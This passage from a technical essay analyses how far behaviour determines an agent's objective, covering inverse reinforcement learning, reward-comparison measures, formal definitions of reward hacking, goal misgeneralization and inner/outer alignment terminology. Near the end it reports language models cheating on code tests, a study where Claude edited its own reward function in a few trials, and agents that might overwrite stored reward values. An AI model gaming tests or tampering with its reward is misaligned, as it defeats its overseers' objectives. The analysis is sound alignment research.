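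An agent that makes mistakes can be more informative. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with a probability that depends on how much the action costs it:

π(a | s) = exp(β·A(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·A(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. The advantage A(s, a) compares the return from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards with the return from acting optimally throughout, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones. The larger β is, the rarer the mistakes. In the cell next to the door, standing still for one step has an advantage of −0.1 and stepping back has an advantage of −0.19. At β = 10, the agent goes to the door 66% of the time, stays put 24% of the time and steps back 10% of the time. With the penalty of 1 for standing still, it would almost never stay put, so an observer can detect a penalty that an optimal agent's behaviour would have hidden.

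Skalse and colleagues show that a Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for the maximum-causal-entropy policy, in which the agent gives up some reward to keep its choices random. Both policies fix the scale of the rewards, but only because the observer knows the amount of noise. An observer who had β wrong by a factor of two would get the scale wrong by the same factor but would still rank policies correctly.

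These results assume that she knows the agent's policy in every state. If she only sees where an optimal agent goes, its behaviour barely constrains the rewards in places it never visits. Suppose there is a side room off the corridor that the agent never enters. A reward function that gives −45 for entering the room and 50 for a prize one step inside fits what she sees. The detour is worth −45 + 0.9 × 50 = 0, which is less than the 0.9 from walking to the door. An agent with that reward function would never enter the room by itself but would go for the prize if someone placed it inside.

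*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar characterization for maximum-causal-entropy behaviour. It proves that, for one starting distribution and one set of dynamics, such behaviour determines rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to events with zero probability. The proof does not assume finitely many states, so the ambiguity is not limited to small toy worlds.

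This ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. If someone wants a reward function only to compute an optimal policy for the environment in which she observed the agent, any member of the class will do, since they all have the same optimal policies there. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes, because their optimal policies may then differ, and this is the case that distinguishes a behavioural objective from a record of past behaviour.

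### Transfer to new dynamics

If someone dries the slippery floor, a step towards the door always succeeds. That step is then worth 1 under the reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping, but nothing under the reward of 0 for arriving and 4 for slipping. A reward of −5 for arriving and 24 for slipping also fits the old behaviour perfectly, because on the wet floor the step averages 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 24 = 0.8. On the dry floor the step is worth −5, so an agent maximizing this reward would stay away from the door.

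Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. Let R₁ be the true reward function, and let τ₁ and τ₂ be the transition probabilities of the old and new environments. For any values L(s, a), there is a reward function R₂, obtained from R₁ by S′-redistribution under τ₁, whose expected reward under τ₂ is L(s, a) for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ. The proof solves two linear equations for each such state and action, one to preserve the expected reward under τ₁ and one to set the expected reward under τ₂ to L(s, a). The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of one another. Any method that relies on behaviour insensitive to S′-redistribution, such as optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy behaviour, therefore leaves rewards unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

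Skalse and Abate show that this can completely reverse behaviour. In their example, an agent moves on a grid that wraps around at its edges. A move to the right takes the agent right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. Two reward functions can both give an average of 1 for moving right, −1 for moving left and 0 for moving up or down, but once the slipping stops, one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left. For instance, one function could give 1 for any move that ends further right, while the other gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal slip to the right, with the signs reversed on the left in both.

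They also prove that the guarantee fails however slightly the dynamics differ. Some pair of reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well are as far apart as possible in the new environment, as measured by a distance that compares how they rank policies. This is a worst case, and in the corridor it requires extreme rewards. If a step towards the door succeeds 81% of the time instead of 80%, making that step worth −1 requires rewards of −35.2 for arriving and 144.8 for slipping. If all rewards had to lie between −1 and 1, the step would be worth between about 0.80 and 0.81, so a small change in the floor would have little effect. Skalse and Abate likewise acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions can remove some of the impossibility results, but this helps only if the true reward function satisfies the restriction, which nobody can check in advance for a trained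 network.

Theorem 4.2 also requires rewards that depend on the successor state. If rewards can depend only on the state and the action, each pair has a single reward, and S′-redistribution cannot change it. This is why the theorem doesn't contradict Amin and Singh, whose rewards depend on states alone. One can usually rewrite a reward for an outcome as a reward for a state by adding states that record what just happened. Skalse and colleagues warn that an observer may have no data about those added states, in which case leaving the successor state out of the reward means making an assumption about the agent.

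Even without it, the reward function is not unique, because potential shaping remains. Skalse and Abate give an example where only the discount factor γ changes. An agent can go from s₀ straight to s₂ or take a detour through s₁. Suppose the reward for going from s₀ to s₁ rises by 90 and the reward for going from s₁ to s₂ falls by 100. At γ = 0.9 the changes cancel, since 0.9 × 100 = 90. At γ = 0.8 the detour gains 90 − 80 = 10, which can make it the best route. An observer who studied a patient agent could therefore badly mispredict a slightly less patient one with the same rewards.

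### Learning from several environments

Many reward functions can explain an agent's behaviour in one environment. Observing the same agent, or several agents with the same reward function, in different environments can narrow them down. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows when two environments are enough. It assumes that rewards depend on the state and the action, and that agents follow maximum-causal-entropy policies with a known amount of noise. In a single environment, an observer can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit the policy, so the reward function has as many free parameters as there are states.

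A second environment adds its own set of unknown state values, but both sets must give the same rewards. This yields one linear equation for every state and action. With |S| states there are 2|S| unknown values, and one degree of freedom always remains because adding a constant to all rewards does not change the agent's behaviour. The rewards are therefore identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues generated pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. In a 100-cell grid, they could identify the rewards up to a constant by varying only how often the agent's moves went wrong, or only the discount factor.

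Rolland and colleagues prove, however, that no number of experts is enough in any environment with an exogenous variable, a part of the state that changes regardless of what the agent does. If an agent can't affect the weather, a reward bonus for rain itself won't change its behaviour, so its behaviour can't show whether the bonus exists. The agent can still respond to rain, for instance by taking shelter.

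A partly recovered reward function can still predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues used a 400-state grid in which a wind of random direction pushed the agent. They never recovered the full reward function, but after watching experts under four different wind distributions, they learned nothing further from additional ones. The reward function they had by then could train an optimal agent for a new wind distribution. Their general condition is that a set of observed environments is enough to train an optimal agent for a new one exactly when watching an expert in the new one would not narrow down the reward function further.

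Feedback also reveals more about a reward function in some environments than in others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) presents an example with two environments. Feedback in the first is enough to recover a reward function that works in both, but even unlimited feedback in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe geometrically how far an expert's behaviour determines its reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the amount of noise in the expert's choices is known. Behaviour in one environment then determines the weights only along certain directions, which together form that environment's identifiable subspace. Behaviour in several environments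 determines the weights along all directions in the sum of their subspaces.

In the corridor, let the two features be "is a door" and "is red". In the training levels they always occur together, so behaviour depends only on the sum of their weights. A level with a blue door at one end and nothing at the other isolates the weight on doors. Subtracting that weight from the sum gives the weight on redness, even though the observer has never seen the agent meet a red ball.

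That last step can fail if the list of features leaves out what the agent cares about. An agent that cares only about red doors would walk to the red door in training and show no interest in the blue one. From this, the observer would calculate a weight of 0 for doors and 1 for redness, and predict that the agent will go to red balls, which it would ignore. To catch the mistake, the observer would need a third feature, "is a red door", and a level that tests it.

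Villin and colleagues also ask which environment to try next. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate, then chooses the one expected to give the most information in directions that earlier demonstrations left poorly determined. After n rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward function in any of these environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, regardless of how many environments are available. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. For environments outside the available set, the guarantee holds only up to a fixed error, because more data cannot determine directions that none of the available environments reveals.

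### A class of rewards relative to environments

On these results, a behavioural objective is a class of reward functions relative to a set 𝓔 of environments. The class contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in each environment in 𝓔 is optimal, or has the assumed kind of noise. Adding environments to 𝓔 can shrink the class but never expand it. If an inference method selects one function from the class, for instance by preferring functions that reward few states, the choice depends on the method as well as the agent.

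The door-seeker and the red-seeker belong to the same class relative to the training levels alone, so the red-seeker's training behaviour does not determine which objective it "really" had during training. The network's internal workings may determine this, but that is a question about its mesa-objective.

Even if 𝓔 includes every possible environment, behaviour is not guaranteed to determine a single reward function. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes behaviour, and neither does changing preferences about things the agent cannot influence. When rewards can depend on the successor state, even functions that assign different relative values to outcomes may fit the same behaviour. In an example from Skalse and Abate, only one action in one state earns a reward. One reward function gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to another, and a second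 function swaps these values. Both rank all policies identically under any dynamics, because in either case the agent does best by taking that action as early and as often as it can.

The class can also shrink too far to be useful. Harris pointed out that if 𝓔 is large enough, only constant reward functions may remain. Two observers who assume different environments, different possible reward functions or different kinds of noise can therefore assign different objectives to the same agent, even if they agree on everything it has done.

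## When a behavioural objective counts as aligned with the base objective

A behavioural objective is aligned with a base objective if the two reward functions are related in the right way, and researchers have proposed several versions of that relation. The strictest requires the functions to be identical, and the loosest requires only that an agent pursuing one does acceptably well on the other. The red-seeker in the corridor counts as aligned under only some of these definitions.

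The base objective is a single reward function, but an agent's behaviour determines only a class of reward functions. That class always includes the function that gives 0 for everything, so alignment can't require every member to match the base objective. Requiring only one member to match doesn't work either if the observer assumes optimal behaviour. The class then includes the base objective only if the agent is optimal under it, so an agent that pursued the right objective imperfectly would not count as aligned. We therefore assume that the observer has chosen one function from the class, such as "1 for reaching something red".

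### Same function, same ranking, same best policy

Requiring the behavioural objective to be identical to the base objective is too strict, because changing the reward for reaching a door from 1 to 2 doesn't change what an agent would do. Requiring the two rewards to be numerically close doesn't work either. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that two reward functions can be far apart numerically and still rank all policies the same way, or be very close and rank them in opposite ways. For example, rewards of 100 and 1 for reaching a door are far apart but equivalent, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close but have opposite effects.

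A more sensible criterion is that both functions rank all policies, bad as well as good, in the same order. In a given environment, this happens exactly when the functions differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. But two objectives that rank policies the same way in one environment may rank them differently in another, as in the slippery floor example.

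A weaker criterion is that both functions have the same optimal policies. For example, a base objective might give 1 for reaching a door, and a behavioural objective might also subtract 1 for standing still. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the door is optimal under both, but they rank some worse policies differently. Waiting for a step before walking to the door scores 0.81 on the base objective and −1 + 0.81 = −0.19 on the behavioural objective, while walking to the empty end scores 0 on both. This doesn't affect a perfect agent, which would do neither. An agent that has to pause before it can tell where the door is would do badly on the base objective, because its own objective ranks walking to an empty end above pausing.

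The red-seeker satisfies all three criteria in the training levels, where the rewards for doors and for redness coincide. No criterion, however strict, can distinguish the two objectives if we apply it only to situations where they cannot differ.

### A distance that limits the loss

Two objectives may also be nearly the same, and a useful measure of distance should show how much an agent can lose on one by pursuing the other. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of such measures. The first step in computing one is to replace each reward function R with a standard version, so that differences which never affect the ranking of policies disappear. One way to do this is

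c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ·V(S′)],

where V(s) is the return that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, would earn from state s under R, and E averages over the possible next states S′. The terms in V remove potential shaping, and the averaging removes S′-redistribution. The second step divides the result by its length, so that the scale of the rewards no longer matters. The third measures how far apart the two results are.

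Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going to a door, going to a red ball and doing nothing, and returns to the same spot each time. Because there is only one state, the first step only subtracts the average of the three rewards from each of them. The base objective (1, 0, 0) becomes (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and dividing by its length gives (0.82, −0.41, −0.41). The table compares five behavioural objectives with the base objective, using half the Euclidean distance so that values lie between 0 and 1.

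| Rewards for door, ball, nothing | Best choice | Distance from (1, 0, 0) | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 4 | Door | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | Door | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0.99, 0 | Door | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0, 1, 0 | Ball | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | Ball or nothing | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows how far the return on the base objective can fall when an agent switches to a policy that the behavioural objective rates at least as high as its current one. It expresses this drop as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns. In the third row, a policy that goes to the door 99% of the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.99 per step under both objectives. Always going to the ball also earns 0.99 under the behavioural objective, but nothing under the base objective. The first three objectives have the same best choice, but the risk to an agent that falls short of that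 choice differs greatly among them.

Skalse and colleagues prove two properties of every STARC distance d. It is sound, which means that for some constant U, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Here J₁ is the expected return under R₁, and the maximum and minimum are over all policies. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss. The distance is also complete, which means that for some positive constant L, there is always a switch that R₂ permits that lowers J₁ by at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). A large distance therefore means that a large loss is possible. In the table, the largest loss is between 1 and about 2.1 times the distance where the distance is nonzero. Any two measures that are both sound and complete differ by at most constant factors, so a different measure with the same guarantees would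 not be substantially better.

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and they do not give a threshold for how small the distance must be. In an experiment on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the regret from optimizing the wrong function, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an older measure. However, distances estimated from samples can be much too large. In a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the estimated distance between two functions was about 0.9 when the true distance was 0, probably because noise in the samples added up. The estimates still ranked the tested functions in the expected order.

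To apply any such measure to a behavioural objective, one must first infer that objective. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the observer's assumption about how the agent turns rewards into behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. A large measured distance from the base objective may therefore result from such a mistaken assumption rather than from the agent's actual objective.

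### Objectives that never pull in opposite directions

One might settle for less than a matching ranking and ask only that the behavioural objective never favour a change that the base objective counts as a loss. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study this condition for a true reward function and the imperfect proxy on which designers train an agent, but it makes sense for any two reward functions. They call the pair hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

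J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable pair may still disagree in one way, since one function can be indifferent between two policies that the other ranks.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the true reward is 1 for each room, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it rates cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy of 1 for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it rates cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more than both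 together.

The safe examples depend on the robot choosing a fixed set of rooms. Suppose it can toss a coin and clean the attic only if the coin lands heads. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, this policy earns 0.5 on average and cleaning only the kitchen earns 0. Under the true reward, the coin-toss policy still earns 0.5 but cleaning only the kitchen earns 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders and the pair is hackable.

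Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same return. *Defining and characterising reward hacking*, a summary of the paper by one of its authors, gives a simpler argument that applies to policies that can remember what they have done. If the pair is unhackable and neither function gives every policy the same return, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. An agent can toss a weighted coin at the start, then follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves the return under each function smoothly from its lowest to its highest value.

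Any other policy π therefore earns the same as the mixture at some λ = α under the first function, and the same as the mixture at some λ = β under the second. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would be better than π under one function and worse under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

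This condition is therefore almost the same as requiring an identical ranking, although it looks much looser. The result also holds when considering only policies that come close to the best under the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic. With a finite list of policies, there are always other unhackable pairs. According to the summary, this is because a reward function can be altered slightly without disturbing the order of the list, and it is probably not much use in practice. Observing an optimal agent also can't establish that the condition holds, because optimal behaviour doesn't show how the agent's objective ranks all the other policies.

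Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if the two disagree only about some elaborate behaviour that training would never find. For example, they note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring disagreements that cause a loss smaller than some amount ε, or weighting disagreements by how likely training is to encounter them.

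*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead uses an existing policy, such as typical human driving, as the standard. The proxy may then differ arbitrarily from the true reward in situations that this policy rarely or never encounters. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the existing policy. In the corridor, suppose the existing policy is to wander at random, which earns ½ on average. The red-seeker averages 1 − q when a share q of the levels are new, so it passes this test unless more than half of the levels are new. The test is a reasonable way to check whether training did any good, but an agent can pass it while pursuing the wrong objective in every situation where the two objectives require different behaviour.

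### What "impact aligned" can mean for an objective

In definitions published in 2020, Hubinger requires the optimal policy for the behavioural objective to be "impact aligned with the base objective". But he had defined impact alignment only between an agent and humans, as the agent taking no actions that people would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. A reward function only assigns numbers, and a reward of 1 for reaching a door does not determine whether missing one door is a nuisance or a disaster.

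The natural translation is to set a tolerance C and require that the agent lose no more than C. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply the mathematics for this in their classification of levels. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal, which here correspond to the base objective R and the behavioural objective R̃. One can say that R̃ is aligned with R in a level θ, up to a tolerance C, if every policy π that is optimal for R̃ in θ satisfies

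max over π′ of J(π′, R; θ) − J(π, R; θ) ≤ C.

The left-hand side is the regret of π under the base objective. If some optimal policy for R̃ has regret above the tolerance, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the level "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

The word "every" is needed because Hubinger refers to "the" optimal policy, and there may be many. For example, if the objective is "1 for reaching a red door", every policy is optimal in a level without red doors, whether the agent goes to a blue door or stands still. The agent might do well on the base objective by luck, but its own objective doesn't favour doing so. This is also why Abdel Sadek and colleagues write "possibly". Training in such a level corrects some agents with this objective, but not one that happens to go to the blue door.

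Unlike unhackability, the condition is also one-sided. It requires pursuing the behavioural objective to be acceptable by the standard of the base objective, but not the reverse. This is appropriate because it doesn't matter how an agent trained perfectly on the base objective would score on the red-seeker's objective. However, the designers have to set the tolerance according to what they want, so this reading of impact alignment with the base objective depends on more than the base objective.

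### Rare levels and powerful agents

A condition on a single level doesn't specify how to combine results across levels. Suppose 2% of levels are new, so q = 0.02, and γ = 1. The red-seeker averages 0.98 and the best policy averages 1, so the red-seeker's expected regret is 0.02. In each new level, its regret is 1, the largest possible. With a tolerance of 0.05, the red-seeker counts as aligned if we use average regret, but misaligned if we use worst-case regret.

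| Criterion, applied to the red-seeker's objective | Training levels only | With 2% new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Same function as the base objective | Met | Not met |
| Same ranking of policies | Met | Not met |
| Same optimal policies | Met | Not met |
| Unhackable | Met | Not met |
| Regret of at most 0.05 in every level | Met | Not met |
| Expected regret of at most 0.05 | Met | Met |
| At least as good as wandering at random, on average | Met | Met |

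Judging alignment by an average is risky because the share of levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the base objective can change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training that comes within ε of the highest possible average return. They prove that if distinguishing levels make up no more than ε of the training levels, some policy meets this standard yet pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training. With ε = 0.02, the red-seeker is such a policy. If 90% of the levels it meets later are distinguishing levels, its expected regret rises from 0.02 to 0.9, although neither its behaviour nor the reward rule has changed. The theorem shows that training permits such a policy, but not how likely gradient descent is to find it.

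Their second theorem concerns a policy's worst-case regret, which is its expected regret under the distribution of levels that is worst for it. If a policy comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its expected regret is at most ε under any distribution over the same levels. The red-seeker can't meet this standard unless ε is 1, because an adversary would give it only new levels. The guarantee assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, and it covers only the levels the adversary can choose.

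Hubinger and colleagues require a robustly aligned mesa-objective to agree with the base objective "across distributions", but they do not specify which distributions or how to measure agreement. Average agreement seems adequate when mistakes do little harm and we know roughly what the agent will face. When one mistake could be irreversible, worst-case agreement is the better standard, even though an agent may fail it because of a situation it is very unlikely to meet.

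Agreement also depends on how capable the agent is. A weak robot that aims to beat someone at chess looks for good moves, but a much stronger robot with the same objective might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger's definitions originally required an agent's behavioural objective to be "aligned with humans". A commenter asked whether an objective counts as aligned if it is harmless at the agent's actual level of ability, or only if it would remain harmless however powerfully the agent pursued it.

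In response, Hubinger revised the definition to refer to the optimal policy, which he explained as what the agent would do if it never made mistakes. This is close to the second option, but which policy is optimal still depends on which policies are available. If the robot can only move chess pieces, its optimal policy is to play well, but that may change if it can also reach the tea, even though its objective is the same. Anyone claiming that two objectives agree must therefore specify what the agent can do as well as the situations it faces.

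Testing only the optimal policy can also be too lenient. The objective that penalizes standing still passes this test in the corridor, but an agent too limited to carry out the optimal policy may do worse on the base objective as it gets better at its behavioural objective. One reason Skalse and colleagues gave for considering all pairs of policies is that training is unpredictable, so an agent cannot be assumed to find the optimum. The optimal-policy test is therefore better suited to agents that will become very capable, while a test over many policies is better for those that will remain imperfect.

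### Where the base objective may have no value

We have assumed that doors in the new levels still earn a reward of 1, whatever their colour. Every door in training was red, so we can't infer this from training. If the base objective has no definite value in the new levels, the behavioural objective can't be aligned or misaligned with it there.

Whether the base objective has a value in a new situation depends on where the rewards come from. If a program gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent touches an object of type "door", anyone can run that program in a new level. A learned reward model also produces a number for any input, though possibly nobody has checked that the number makes sense for that input. But if a person scored each training episode by hand, or the loss compares outputs with a fixed list of correct answers, a new situation has no score until someone supplies one.

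Definitions of misalignment often assume that behaviour can be scored. Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, describes inner misalignment as competent but undesirable behaviour that gets low reward "according to the original reward function". Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward signal reliably favours the true goal in the rare levels that distinguish that goal from the proxy. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as underspecified there.

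Commenters on Hubinger's definitions raised the problem for outer alignment. He had called an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", behave as people intend. The commenters asked where the infinite data would come from. If it means only the data a model has encountered, the model could score perfectly by memorizing the right answer to each item, yet do anything at all with a new input. Since such a model exists for any objective, no objective would count as outer aligned.

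One commenter suggested that Hubinger must mean all the data the model could ever encounter. Hubinger replied that this was stronger than he needed and harder to define, because it depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. He required only that the model give an optimal answer to every input it actually receives, during or after training. Another commenter doubted that this answered the objection, because that set of inputs is also finite and a model could memorize it too.

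Hubinger's reply excludes a model that has memorized only its training data, since that model would fail as soon as it met something new. A model that had memorized the right response to everything it would ever face would never do anything wrong, so calling it a success seems harmless. The reply has a different weakness, which is that it counts only the inputs that actually arise. A red-seeker that never meets a blue door is therefore aligned, while the same network is not aligned in a neighbouring building where it does meet one. Alignment then depends partly on luck, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to use the agent.

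When asked about a changing world, Hubinger replied that one can treat the changes as part of a more abstract state. He conceded that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, which is a more serious difficulty. He wrote that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases.

The same concession applies to agreement between the behavioural and base objectives. In situations where the base objective is undefined, an agent can be aligned only with some extension of it, so whether the agent counts as aligned depends on the extension chosen. The red-seeker is misaligned if the reward program checks for doors, but aligned if it checks for red pixels, even though both programs would have produced exactly the same training. In the second case, the door-seeker is misaligned. The designers may dislike that result, but their objection is then to the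 base objective. Where no program exists, people usually choose the extension by considering what the designers wanted, which blurs the line between inner and outer alignment.

### Whether a loss and a goal can agree at all

A more radical objection is that the base objective and the mesa-objective take different inputs. The base optimizer searches through systems, so the base objective scores systems, while a mesa-optimizer searches through possible outputs or plans, so its mesa-objective scores those. One forum post argues on this basis that robust alignment, as the 2019 paper defines it, may be impossible, because its author saw no general way in which the two functions could "agree". He acknowledged that his formalization might be at fault, and that one might be able to define a comparison for particular classes of base objective.

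One of several readers who replied gave the example of two robots, one that would turn everything on Earth into paperclips and another that would turn it all into staples. Each robot searches over its own actions, so the argument would imply that their goals cannot conflict. Yet both goals concern the same world, and they can be compared by writing each as a function of that world's states. Another reader considered a table of action values for an environment with three states, trained until the values stop changing, and could not see how such a system has failed to learn its base objective. Strictly, this example concerns only behaviour, because looking up the best entry in a table is hardly a search guided by a mesa-objective.

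A third reply sketched how to convert one kind of function into the other. Training generally scores a system s by what it does on tasks x drawn from some distribution D, so one can write the base objective as an average

F(s) = E over x from D of u(x, s(x)),

where u scores a single output on a single task. If each plan that the mesa-optimizer considers corresponds to an output, its mesa-objective also scores outputs on tasks, and one can compare it with u. In the corridor, u is 1 if the agent ends at a door, and the red-seeker's objective is 1 if it ends at something red. Both are functions of where the agent ends up.

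This answers the objection for simple cases, but the correspondence may be hard to find. As one reader observed, the base objective is usually defined in terms of the world as people describe it, whereas a mesa-objective is defined in terms of the system's own model of the world, which may divide it up differently. The behavioural objective avoids this problem because the observer chooses the states and actions over which she infers a reward function. She can then compare that function directly with the base objective, though her list of states may omit distinctions that the agent makes.

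Alex Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a related argument about reward. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another, but he thinks reward only reinforces computations and need not express what anyone wants. In *Four usages of loss in AI*, he argues that describing loss functions as "aligned" encourages bad habits of thought at best and is "nonsensical at worst". *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* compares a loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the finished statue. Turner would prefer designers to describe how they want the agent to think and act, then explain why a given loss function would produce such an agent.

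Suppose the designers of the corridor try to speed up learning by adding a bonus of 0.3 for every step towards the door, with no penalty for stepping back. With γ = 0.9, walking from the middle to the door earns 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.47. Stepping towards the door and back forever earns 0.3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.58. An agent that goes to doors is therefore not optimal under this base objective, but it is the agent the designers hoped the bonus would help to produce. If training ends with such an agent, they have no reason to want it to match the reward more closely.

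The example supports Turner's advice not to treat agreement with the reward as an end in itself. But comparing the two objectives is still meaningful, since the calculation found a difference of 0.11 between them. The comparison was also useful, because it showed that a more thorough optimizer of the same reward would never reach the door.

Hubinger, a co-author of the 2019 paper, answered Turner that calling the criterion for reinforcement an "objective" is a choice of words. He said that he and his co-authors had always understood training as reinforcement of existing computations, and that the paper's account of deception would make no sense otherwise. He added that people often do structure reward functions as objectives. Turner replied that a reward automatically becomes a system's goal only in hard-coded planners, which he did not expect to lead to advanced AI. Another participant suggested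 separating the learning algorithm's target from the learned policy's target, which is essentially the distinction between base and behavioural objectives.

Turner returned to the subject in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, after language models began cheating on tests of their code. He distinguishes satisfying a specification in unintended ways from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward value. He reports that when Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards editing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

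A commenter on that post described a "weak" reward optimizer as one that does whatever would make the untampered reward function return a higher value, and a "strong" one as one that would also overwrite the stored value. The two behave alike and earn the same rewards as long as neither can reach that value. If they can overwrite it, the weak optimizer still does what the base objective rewards, but the strong one may abandon the task. Even an agent that appears to pursue reward itself can therefore be misaligned with the base objective, if it aims to increase the number in the computer's memory rather than what the untampered function would return.

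## The definition of objective robustness and what follows from it

An agent is objective robust if perfectly pursuing its behavioural objective would be acceptable by the standard of the base objective. Hubinger (2020) gave this definition as one of a set in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*. Researchers had been using "inner alignment" narrowly, to mean that the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective, and broadly, to mean that an agent's objective carries over to new situations along with its skills. Hubinger kept "inner alignment" for the narrow sense and used "objective robustness" for the broad one.

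| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent does nothing that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | Flawless pursuit of the behavioural objective would be impact aligned with people |
| Outer alignment | Any model that performed optimally on the base objective would be intent aligned |
| Robustness | The agent does well on the base objective, even outside the training distribution |
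| Objective robustness | Flawless pursuit of the behavioural objective would be impact aligned with the base objective |
| Capability robustness | The agent does well on its behavioural objective, even outside the training distribution |
| Inner alignment | Flawless pursuit of a learned optimizer's mesa-objective would be impact aligned with the base objective |

"Flawless pursuit" here stands for the optimal policy. Hubinger first tried to define intent alignment in terms of outer alignment, but his definition of outer alignment referred to intent alignment. After a reader pointed out this circularity, he revised the definition of intent alignment to refer to the optimal policy instead.

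The definition of objective robustness does not mention new situations, but in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Abram Demski noted that the word "behavioral" is supposed to imply them. The red-seeker could count as objective robust if we considered only the training levels, so the environments used to determine the behavioural objective have to include those the agent meets after training.

### Three implications

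Hubinger arranged the terms in a diagram whose arrows are implications:

1. If a learned optimizer is inner aligned, it is objective robust.
2. If the base objective is outer aligned and the agent is objective robust, the agent is intent aligned.
3. If an agent is intent aligned and capability robust, it is impact aligned.

The converses need not hold. An agent that can do very little may be harmless whatever its objective. Inner and outer alignment together do not guarantee impact alignment, because an agent with a good objective may still pursue it badly in unfamiliar situations.

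Hubinger drew a second version of the diagram using the same definitions. In it, objective robustness and capability robustness together give robustness, and robustness and outer alignment together give impact alignment.

### From the mesa-objective to behaviour

The first implication does not follow from the definitions alone, because inner alignment concerns the mesa-objective and objective robustness concerns the behavioural objective. Hubinger connects them by assuming that a learned optimizer's behavioural objective "should match its mesa-objective".

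Suppose a learned optimizer in the corridor searches for routes to doors, but in the new levels it mistakes red objects for doors and walks to them. An inference method that assumes optimal choices will recover "1 for reaching something red". The agent is then inner aligned but not objective robust. A method that accounted for this mistake would recover "1 for reaching a door", and the first implication would hold. Whether it holds therefore depends on how "perfect" IRL handles mistakes.

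A false belief can also hide a bad mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well and gets good scores in training, so its behaviour suggests an objective its designers would be happy with. If it later finds out that the dirt still exists, it will stop cleaning.

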